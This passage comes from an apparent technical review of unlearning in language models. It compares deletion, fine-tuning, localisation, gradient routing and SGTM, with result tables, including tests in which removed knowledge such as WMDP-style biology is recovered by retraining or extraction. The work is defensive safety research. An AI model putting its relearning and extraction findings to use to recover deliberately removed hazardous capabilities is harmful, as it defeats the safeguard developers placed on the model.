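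Like deletion, UNDO directly weakens existing weights, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking them without adding noise can also work. But UNDO doesn't require localisation, because it damages the whole network and the edited model's outputs determine what gets rebuilt. The edited model could also be produced by pruning, but Lee and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods for that first step.

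### Moving the weights away from their starting point

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of an unlearned model's weights that predict how well the model resists relearning. One was the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and unlearned weights. Another was whether the loss stays low along the straight line between them. If the loss rises sharply, the unlearned model has moved into a separate region of low loss, and further training is less likely to return it to the original region.

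This finding led to unlearning methods that push the weights further from the original model, and these resisted relearning better than earlier methods. The evidence comes from image classifiers that had to forget individual examples, which is a very different task from removing a skill from a language model.

Moving a model's weights a long way doesn't by itself guarantee removal, because the weights can change a great deal without changing what the model does. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the layer's output the same. Changes like this could satisfy a loss that rewards only distance from the original weights.

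A small deletion also doesn't move a model far from its original weights. Zeroing 2% of the weights, if they are of typical size, moves the model by √0.02, or about 14%, of the length of its weight vector. Shrinking every weight to 40% of its value, as UNDO does when α = 0.6, moves it by about 60%. If distance matters as much in language models as Siddiqui and colleagues found in image classifiers, pruning a few neurons would give little protection against relearning unless those neurons were especially hard to replace.

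A related remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights around which the loss stays fairly flat, so that small later changes have less effect. Suslik and colleagues added it to RMU and CRISP, but it changed accuracy after retraining by only about one percentage point. They think it works better when unlearning can change all of a model's parameters, whereas RMU and CRISP change only some.

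### Deletion and fine-tuning in the same test

Chen and colleagues' TOFU comparison was inconclusive because selective pruning withstood further training better than the gradient-based methods on only one of the two models.

Suslik and colleagues provide a comparison for weight directions and for knowledge from the models' original training. Their SNMF method finds groups of feed-forward neurons that are active together on text about a concept. It converts each group into a direction f of length 1, and removes that direction from the weights that read the layer's input and from those that write its output. For the output weights of the selected neurons, the edit is

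W′ = W − δ (W f) fᵀ.

Setting δ to 1 removes the direction exactly. Suslik and colleagues also tried larger values, up to 10, which reverse the direction. The edit affects fewer than 3% of the feed-forward neurons in Gemma 2 2B and fewer than 5% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about five removed concepts, averaged over five runs. Guessing gives 25%. EMBER, the edit to the token embeddings, is used alone or with another method.

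| Method | Gemma: after removal | Gemma: after retraining | Llama: after removal | Llama: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.8% | 58.9% | 23.0% | 67.9% |
| CRISP | 39.4% | 62.6% | 32.6% | 74.2% |
| SNMF | 48.1% | 54.1% | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| EMBER alone | 52.1% | 57.4% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| RMU with EMBER | 31.8% | 51.8% | 22.7% | 44.8% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 47.5% | 26.1% | 50.2% |
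| SNMF with EMBER | 40.1% | 47.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |

On Llama, RMU at first removed far more knowledge of the concepts than SNMF did, but after retraining the RMU model scored higher on them, having regained 44.9 points to SNMF's 9.2. On Gemma, the SNMF model also scored lower after retraining, but only by about five points. General damage doesn't explain much of the difference, since the two methods had similar effects on related subjects and SNMF's MMLU scores were only about two points lower.

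Adding EMBER made every method more resistant to relearning. Suslik and colleagues conclude that knowledge left in the embeddings makes relearning easier. The size of the edit may also have helped. The researchers tried subtracting between half and 200 times the amount of the concept found in each embedding, and on Llama the removal grew stronger up to about 50 to 100 times that amount. Edits that large move a few embeddings far from their original values, and a short round of retraining may not move them back. Suslik and colleagues didn't report a relearning test for random changes of the same size, which could have separated these explanations.

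They suggest that methods that locate knowledge before editing it inherently resist relearning better than fine-tuning does. The PISCES results only partly support this, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit also change chosen weights, yet neither resisted retraining on Llama. Both overwrite facts instead of removing directions, so the type of edit may matter more than whether the developer located the knowledge first.

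The comparison also lacks a reference model trained from scratch without the concepts. It is therefore unclear whether the SNMF and EMBER model with 40.8% accuracy on Llama still contained traces of the concepts or learned about as much from the retraining text as a model that had never encountered them would.

Nobody appears to have published a relearning test for components found by APD, SPD or VPD. The mathematics of training gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a developer deletes a subcomponent u vᵀ from a weight matrix. For an activation x entering the layer and a gradient g at its output, the part of the weight gradient that would rebuild the subcomponent is proportional to

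(u·g)(v·x).

The value of v·x stays large if earlier layers still produce the feature that the subcomponent read. The value of u·g can stay large if later layers still use what it wrote. Deleting one subcomponent doesn't change the weights of any other layer, so further training could rebuild it directly. A fully zeroed neuron receives no gradient, so further training can't rebuild it this way.

Deleting related subcomponents in several layers could make both values small, since little would then produce the feature or respond to it. This might help explain why SNMF, which can edit a range of layers, resisted relearning better than RMU, which leaves every layer after its chosen one unchanged. This is a conjecture, because Suslik and colleagues didn't compare single-layer and multi-layer edits in a relearning test.

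The German edit in the 67-million-parameter model would be a practical way to test this. Researchers could delete one German subcomponent in one copy and a chain of them in another, and fine-tune a third copy to forget German. The model is small enough that they could also train a reference model without German. They could then measure how quickly all four learn German from the same text.

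## Whether knowing where knowledge is stored helps to remove it

A developer who deletes part of a network to remove a capability assumes that a search has found the weights responsible for it, and that editing those weights removes it better than editing others. The search may find the wrong weights, and even if it finds the right ones, editing others may work just as well.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

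*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where a model seemed to store a fact with where an edit could change it. The study used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and 652 facts that the model could recall correctly.

The facts were located by causal tracing. In this method, the researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records its activations. The researcher then runs the model again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, the researcher copies the recorded outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers into the noisy run. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

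Hase and colleagues changed facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's developers had picked layer 6 of GPT-J because causal tracing pointed to the early and middle layers on average. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine layers and compared the results with the tracing for that fact.

ROME edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96%. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing had located there (correlation −0.13).

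Hase and colleagues also tested whether location matters more for erasing a fact than for replacing it. They tried lowering the probability of the true answer, along with three other variants of the task, and added fine-tuning of one layer or five as editing methods. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because all layers add to the same running total, a change in one can override what the others contribute. This also weakens a common way of checking where a fact is stored, which is to edit the model at that location and see whether its behaviour changes, because edits in many other places might have produced the same change.

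However, these experiments measured an edit's success by the model's output. An edit that changes the model's answer can leave the original information in the weights, so a place where a developer can change an answer may not be a place where they can erase the knowledge behind it. The experiments also covered only short English prompts about simple facts.

How well tracing predicts where edits will succeed also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, gradients and switching off feed-forward layers all pointed to similar locations. In LLaDA, these were also the best layers to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because edits kept working in later layers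 where the tracing effect had faded. Both correlations compare groups of layers, so even the high one doesn't show that tracing can find the best layer for an individual fact.

### Training the right weights and the wrong ones

Causal tracing might have found the wrong locations. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by deciding in advance which weights would learn the knowledge. They worked with value vectors, their name for the outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

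The first experiment tested three existing methods of finding the value vectors most relevant to a tenth of the TOFU biographies. Each method selected 10% of the vectors, and only those were trained, using negative preference optimisation. On both models, choosing the vectors at random gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods. Two of the methods, MemFlex and WAGLE, originally selected other kinds of unit, so adapting them to value vectors may have made them less effective.

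The controlled experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the 90% of biographies that it should keep. This model is the retrained reference.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the remaining biographies.
3. Unlearn the remaining biographies twice from the resulting model, once by changing only the vectors that learned them and once by changing only a different random 10%.

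The table shows how well each version balanced forgetting and retention over the whole unlearning run. Higher scores are better. WGA is weighted gradient ascent, and DPO is a related method that trains the model to prefer a different answer.

| Method | Llama: right vectors | Llama: other vectors | OLMo: right vectors | OLMo: other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
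| Negative preference optimisation | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences between changing the right vectors and changing others was statistically significant, but the choice of training method made a large difference. A loss based on the final output may have been too indirect to benefit from the right location, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues also trained Llama to match the reference model's feed-forward outputs at every layer. Changing the other vectors still worked about as well as changing the right ones. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of parameters.

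That conclusion holds for the model's outputs but is doubtful for erasure. In the runs that changed the other vectors, the vectors that had learned the biographies stayed frozen, so they kept everything they had learned. The edited vectors must have learned to counteract them. The design of these runs therefore guaranteed suppression rather than erasure, however good the scores, and the experiment didn't include a relearning test that could have revealed this.

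The result also doesn't apply to deletion. Training can adjust unrelated weights so that they cancel an unwanted output, but setting those weights to zero would be very unlikely to do so. Deletion therefore depends more than training on finding the right weights.

### Training only the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that location matters, but that causal tracing finds the wrong stage of recall. When a model reads an athlete's name, early feed-forward layers add information about the person, including their sport, to the activations. Later attention heads and feed-forward layers extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Blocking the extraction may stop the model from completing one kind of sentence, but the information is still available to any other mechanism that can read it. Changing the early feed-forward layers should stop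 them from adding the information.

The researchers found these layers in two ways. For 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

Probes wouldn't work for CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, because the answers don't fall into a few categories. Guo and colleagues instead used path patching, which corrupts the signal from one component to another and measures the effect on the answer. They first found the components that directly affect the output and took these to be the extraction mechanism. They then looked for feed-forward layers that affect the answer by sending information to that mechanism, and treated these as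 the lookup layers.

They then fine-tuned only the chosen layers, adding loss terms to preserve other facts and general text. The table shows results for making the models forget that basketball players play basketball. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
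|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Found by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After the components found by attribution patching were trained, the models never gave the right sport in the original format but could usually pick it from a list. Training the lookup layers removed this ability too, but so did training the whole model or all the feed-forward layers. The models with trained lookup layers picked the right sport 11% of the time, below the guessing rate of 25%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the right answer, not that they had forgotten more. The random baseline is weak because it barely forgot the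 sport even in the original format.

The advantage was larger when Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport. In multiple-choice questions, the models chose the new sport far more often after training on the lookup layers than after any other edit shown in the main comparison. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers also carried over best to multiple-choice questions, and it usually carried over best to reworded prompts. It changed slightly fewer of the answers that the models were meant to keep about similar subjects.

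They also ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining the model on half of the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 20% is not evidence that any knowledge survived.

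An appendix to the paper weakens this result. In the remaining baselines reported there, training the whole model, all the feed-forward layers, random components or random feed-forward layers was competitive with training the lookup layers. The test therefore shows that causal tracing was a poor way to choose what to train, but it gives little evidence that finding the lookup layers is better than not locating the knowledge at all.

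The other relearning tests couldn't distinguish between the methods. On the CounterFact facts, the retraining was too weak, and no edited model regained more than 7% accuracy. When the models were edited to forget every player of one sport, they all recovered completely, because retraining on half the players also teaches them the answer for the rest.

Probing the edited models gives some further support for editing the lookup layers. Probes could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by output tracing, and they were least accurate after edits to the lookup layers. This is partly expected, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the sports layers. In Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model or random feed-forward layers again worked about as well as editing the lookup layers.

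### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) knew where the knowledge was stored and tried to bring it back after removal. They point out that judging one localisation method against another measures only whether the two agree. So, like Lee, Hwang and colleagues, they chose where the knowledge would be stored before the model saw the data.

They continued training OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded embeddings, normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Using a masked-gradient technique from earlier work, they let text about a person change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight.

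Boglioni and colleagues trained personal details into a model through separate groups of weights, with no weight in more than one group. The training left general ability largely unchanged. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence), they chose 100 people to forget and 100 to keep, using only details that the model had memorised. The people to forget came from three groups and the people to keep from three others, so the details to forget had entered through 15% of the eligible weights.

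They tested three existing methods and a fourth called OracleGrad. SimNPO is a version of negative preference optimisation that doesn't need the original model for comparison. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. AlphaEdit, one of the fact-overwriting methods compared with PISCES, is a successor to ROME designed to leave other knowledge unchanged. OracleGrad is given the correct weights and applies gradient ascent with a retain term only to those weights.

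The precision score measures whether a method changed the weights that had learned the unwanted details, called the target area here, more than it changed other weights. It is the probability that a randomly chosen weight in the target area ranks above a randomly chosen weight outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Boglioni and colleagues ranked the weights in several ways, such as by how far they moved or whether they moved back towards their earlier values, and reported the ranking most favourable to each method.

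The table shows results for email addresses. Recall is the share of tokens in the correct answer that the model still predicts.

| Method | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B | Recall of forgotten emails, 1B | Recall of forgotten emails, 7B | MMLU change, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
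| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The precision scores hardly differed for the other kinds of detail. AlphaEdit and MemFlex never scored above 0.501, SimNPO never above 0.516, and OracleGrad never scored below 0.910. OracleGrad's high score is unsurprising, since it could change only the right weights.

On the 7B model, MemFlex and OracleGrad suppressed the email addresses equally well and lowered the MMLU score by an equally small amount, although MemFlex's changes were unrelated to where the addresses were stored. Someone looking only at the outputs would not have seen this difference. SimNPO's results also show that strong forgetting can damage a model's general performance when the edit isn't confined to the right weights. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points across the four kinds of detail, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

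To test whether the details would resurface, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models to answer questions about a separate group of invented people whom the models had memorised. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people it revealed details about at least once. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex revealed many of the email addresses. Those edited with SimNPO revealed fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad revealed the fewest.

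However, SimNPO resisted as well as OracleGrad on phone numbers and driver's licences, and the 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. Precise targeting therefore isn't the only way to withstand this test. The details that leaked after SimNPO and OracleGrad often belonged to the same people, which suggests that some details are hard to remove by any method.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that a simple training method can erase knowledge robustly if it changes the right weights. However, OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its loss and the weights it changes, and they didn't separate these effects by also applying OracleGrad's training to a random 15% of the weights or to the whole model. The choice of weights probably accounts for much of OracleGrad's success, because gradient ascent with a retain term did worse than negative preference optimisation on the larger model in the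 earlier TOFU comparison.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues included the control that LACUNA lacks but didn't test whether the knowledge would return, so their results are compatible with LACUNA's. Unlearning can produce the desired outputs even when it trains the wrong weights, but training the weights that store the knowledge seems to make the forgotten details harder to recover.

### Artificial and natural storage

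In both experiments, researchers forced the knowledge into chosen weights, whereas ordinary training may spread a fact much more widely. The LACUNA models memorised fewer details than models trained without masks, and masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights were too small for reliable memorisation. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge storage in ordinary models "may not always be very localized". They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to particular weights from the start.

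Randomly scattered individual weights are also unusually hard to locate, because the masks follow no pattern that a search could exploit. A rank-one edit normally changes almost every entry in a matrix, so it would score close to 0.5 even if it removed exactly the right direction. The score therefore suits methods that select individual weights better than it suits parameter decomposition. In early tests, masks made of whole neurons and attention heads held the personal details about as well as scattered weights did, and a version of LACUNA built on them would be a fairer test for neuron pruning.

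There is some evidence that ordinary models store knowledge in concentrated form. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) describes hundreds of "concept vectors", directions in the weights of two language models that each encode a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

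However, these are only the concepts for which the researchers could find a vector, so the result doesn't show that most knowledge is as concentrated. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting it isn't, in which search methods linked different memorised passages to largely the same neurons.

### Locations that move during training

A correct map of a model can also go out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how the circuits behind various tasks changed while they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A circuit is the small set of components (here, weight matrices) and connections that a task depends on. They measured how far a circuit had shifted by adding up the changes in the importance of every connection.

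Circuits changed substantially, even for tasks the models already did well. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving feed-forward layers. Chen, Chen and colleagues relate this to a rough division between attention, which supports skills such as continuing a pattern, and feed-forward layers, which hold facts.

They then compared fine-tuning the whole model with fine-tuning only 800 components. On arithmetic, training the components in the original circuit worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 random ones, so the benefit seems to have come from changing fewer parameters. Using the circuit from a model that had already finished fine-tuning gave a clear advantage, but a developer wouldn't normally have that circuit in advance.

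The same study used training to remove biological knowledge covered by the WMDP test and induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern (after "A B … A", the model predicts "B"). Forgetting is the error rate on the removed capability, and retention is accuracy on a set of general science questions.

| Components trained | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
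|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random selection | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Original circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

For biology, using the circuit improved forgetting by 2.0 points and retention by 1.6 points over a random selection. For induction, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. The circuit for induction also shifted more during training. This fits the idea that knowing the location helps more with removing facts than with removing skills that depend on attention, but the differences are small and come from one example of each.

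Chen, Chen and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for knowledge editing, which doesn't require a long training run. Drift should still matter less for a single deletion, since the developer can delete the located parts before the knowledge moves. It becomes a problem if the developer trains the model to repair the damage, or if someone else fine-tunes it later. Attention components that were unimportant at the time of the deletion could then take over the skill. Coding probably depends heavily on attention, for example to match brackets or reuse variable names, so a record of which components it uses may go out of date quickly.

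### Choosing the weights and choosing the edit

For lasting removal, choosing the right weights seems to matter more than whether the developer zeroes or trains them. Guo and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they tried both. Besides fine-tuning the located layers, they trained masks that set individual weights to zero and left the others unchanged. When they removed basketball facts this way, the removal again carried over to multiple-choice questions only if the zeroed weights were in the lookup layers. When they chose components by tracing, both kinds of edit stopped the model from completing the original sentence but not from recognising the answer.

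The masks also show that training doesn't automatically find the source of a fact. In a CounterFact experiment, the search could zero about 6 million weights anywhere in the model. It zeroed 1.3% of the weights in the attention heads that extract facts, but only 0.10% of those in the lookup layers. A loss that depends on the output rewards any change that blocks the answer, whether the developer uses the loss to adjust weights or to choose which to delete.

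Zeroing the right weights works only if they do little else, so it can't always replace training them. The weights that learned the personal details in LACUNA were already part of a working language model. Setting 15% of the eligible weights to zero would probably do serious harm, whereas OracleGrad could adjust them and preserve most of their other functions. Sondej and colleagues found that, when removing Python, it was best to change roughly half of the trained weights, and a developer couldn't simply delete those weights for the same reason.

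LACUNA's models would allow a direct test of whether the location of an edit matters more than the type of edit. Researchers could zero the weights that learned the personal details in one copy, return them to their earlier values in another, and train them in a third. They could make the same three edits to an equal number of randomly chosen weights in three more copies, then try to recover the details from all six. If location matters more, the details should be harder to recover from each of the three copies edited in the right place than from any of the other three. This test would not answer the question for skills such as coding, because nobody has built a model in which the location of such a skill is known.

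## Collateral damage and training that keeps skills apart

Even an edit that changes only the weights a capability uses will damage other skills that use the same weights. Closely related skills are the most likely to share them. A developer can search for a less damaging edit, or train the model from the start so that the target capability shares fewer weights with other skills.

### Why neighbouring skills suffer first

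The earlier two-feature example explains part of the pattern. Both the bare training step and the deletion damaged the feature meant to stay, because it overlapped with the target. In a linear layer, the damage from a training step is proportional to this overlap, so it is greatest for the inputs most like the forget text.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and used three training methods to make Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B forget them. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity was 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on the remaining topics. The three groups of passages ranked in the same order for both models and all three methods.

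Gradient ascent had no retain term here, so heavy general damage is unsurprising. The other two methods caused less damage but also much less forgetting, raising perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%. Su and colleagues also tested the gradient-ascent models with multiple-choice questions based on the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The last two drops are close, so this test only weakly supports the idea that damage decreases with distance from the forget set.

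A model that used only features of the two texts, such as their distance in an embedding space, could also predict much of the damage before any unlearning. For Llama and gradient ascent, it explained about 82% of the variation in relative damage on topics it hadn't trained on. A developer could use this kind of forecast to choose between candidate forget sets. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of forecast with deletion.

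An average retain score can hide this damage. If 200 of a test's 10,000 questions concern subjects close to the target, and accuracy on those 200 falls from 60% to 30%, the overall score drops by only 0.6 points. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports this problem in classifiers made to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The harm was concentrated in the retained images closest to the forgotten class, and average accuracy across all retained images could hide it.

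The retain term in a training loss has the same weakness because it is also an average. Neighbouring subjects may make up a tiny part of the retain set or be missing from it, as Italian was in the German experiment. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) proposes sampling retain examples more often the closer they are to the forget set. This should help, but only with subjects for which the developer has text.

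Some loss of performance near the target is unavoidable, even in a model retrained without the forget data. A model that never read any biology, for example, would presumably be worse at medicine. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore compares unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones and counts a loss as collateral damage only if retraining would have avoided it. Even by this stricter measure, the damage was concentrated near the forget set.

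### Gradient routing

Deletion would be precise if a model kept the unwanted capability in neurons that did nothing else. A developer who controls the original training can try to bring this about. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control which parts of a network each piece of text can change. In a chosen layer, they replace the activations a with

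m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a),

where m is a list of numbers, usually zeros and ones, and stop(a) has the same values as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms add up to a, so the model's predictions stay the same. In the backward pass, however, the gradient for each activation is multiplied by its entry in m. If that entry is 0 for some text, the text can't train the weights that feed that neuron.

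To make a capability deletable, they used three steps, called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons with random weights to certain layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget text, reduce the learning rate for the original neurons in those layers, possibly below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain text to repair the damage.

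The method was tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When some of these stories had no label, the method removed more of the targeted capability than either RMU or data filtering (training a model from scratch without the labelled stories). This advantage remained after retraining on 64 forget stories. But performance on the other stories fell, and it fell further as more text went through the masks.

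When every story to be forgotten was labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. After correcting for general damage, gradient routing only matched RMU. Deleting the extra neurons and then also applying RMU gave a more robust result than either method alone, an early sign that separating a capability can also help fine-tuning-based unlearning.

A larger test shows that deletion itself can be imprecise. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text, which repaired most of the damage, and retrained it on two virology examples. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above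 it on web text, increases of about 20% and 3% in perplexity.

The loss on the rest of the virology text rose almost as much, so the 20 tokens alone don't explain the result. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once labelled text has trained a group of neurons to handle a subject, those neurons also become active on unlabelled text about it and reduce the model's errors there, so other neurons have less to learn. In another model, the researchers routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the activations, and that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

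### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves part of every transformer block for the capability the developer may want to remove. The main experiment targeted biology and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block. All other weights, including the embeddings, were for everything else.

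Training then depends on the label of the text:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Gradients for all unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | All |
| Labelled as not biology | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |

The training described in the first row keeps labelled biology out of the main network. The training in the last row gets the main network to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does less harm. Unlabelled text updates all the weights, so the method relies on absorption to direct any biology in that text towards the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

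SGTM differs from the earlier method mainly by masking the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. Masking an activation's gradient stops the training signal from reaching earlier layers through that neuron, which disrupts learning there. It also leaves the neuron's outgoing weights free to change, so some of the unwanted material can still get into them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of which came from biology articles. They labelled a tenth of the other articles as not biology and left the rest unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

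The table converts each model's final loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that ordinary training on all the data would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. The penalty should be high for biology, the capability being removed, and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
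| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because both filtered models trained for the full number of steps, and therefore on more general text. Elsewhere, the same paper reports SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 6%.

SGTM removed the most biology, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The weak filter let the model learn from these passages, while SGTM could absorb part of that knowledge into the reserved weights. SGTM also preserved far more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter. Compared with the weak filter, however, it lost a great deal of neighbouring knowledge and removed only modestly more biology. A developer who cared more about keeping medical knowledge than about removing the last traces of biology might reasonably choose the weak filter.

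Shilov and colleagues argue for SGTM by comparing models throughout training. At any given loss on retained text, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. This compares the finished SGTM model with filtered models that hadn't finished training. The comparison is fair if the developer wants to remove as much as possible at a fixed level of ability, but not if the developer has a fixed computing budget and wants the best general model.

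### Wrong labels and relearning

SGTM's clearest advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. A filter leaves all of that unlabelled text in the training data. To measure how much of it still influenced the SGTM model, they calculated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to train on to reach the same loss on Spanish.

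When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter SGTM model was about as good at Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled material had therefore leaked into the main network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The researchers also found that unlabelled Spanish text would produce the largest changes, relative to weight size, mainly in the reserved weights, as absorption predicts.

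Spanish is an easy case because its vocabulary distinguishes it from English. Unlabelled code among technical prose would be harder to distinguish. SGTM also left the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until each model's loss on biology fell to that of a model trained normally on all the data.

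| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model needed seven times as many steps as the RMU model to relearn biology. The comparison with models trained on filtered data is more informative, because they approximate a model retrained without biology. After deletion, the SGTM model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never trained on biology articles. Relearning took about two-thirds as many tokens as the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data, compared with about a tenth for RMU. SGTM therefore comes close to meeting Google DeepMind's strict definition of removal.

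The SGTM model's weaker general ability could explain part of its slow relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same loss on general text as the SGTM model. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, but its loss on biology fell faster at first. They take the faster initial drop as a sign that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

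This result is weak evidence about pruning an ordinary model, because training had put most of the biology knowledge in the deleted neurons and nobody had to search for them. The relearning test also included only one fine-tuning method, at one setting, and that method had to work on a model whose training had not separated the skills.

### The costs of deciding in advance

All of this requires the developer to choose the target capability before pretraining. Using SGTM to remove an unexpected capability from a finished model would require another full training run. The developer also needs labels for a good part of the relevant text, though some can be missing or wrong.

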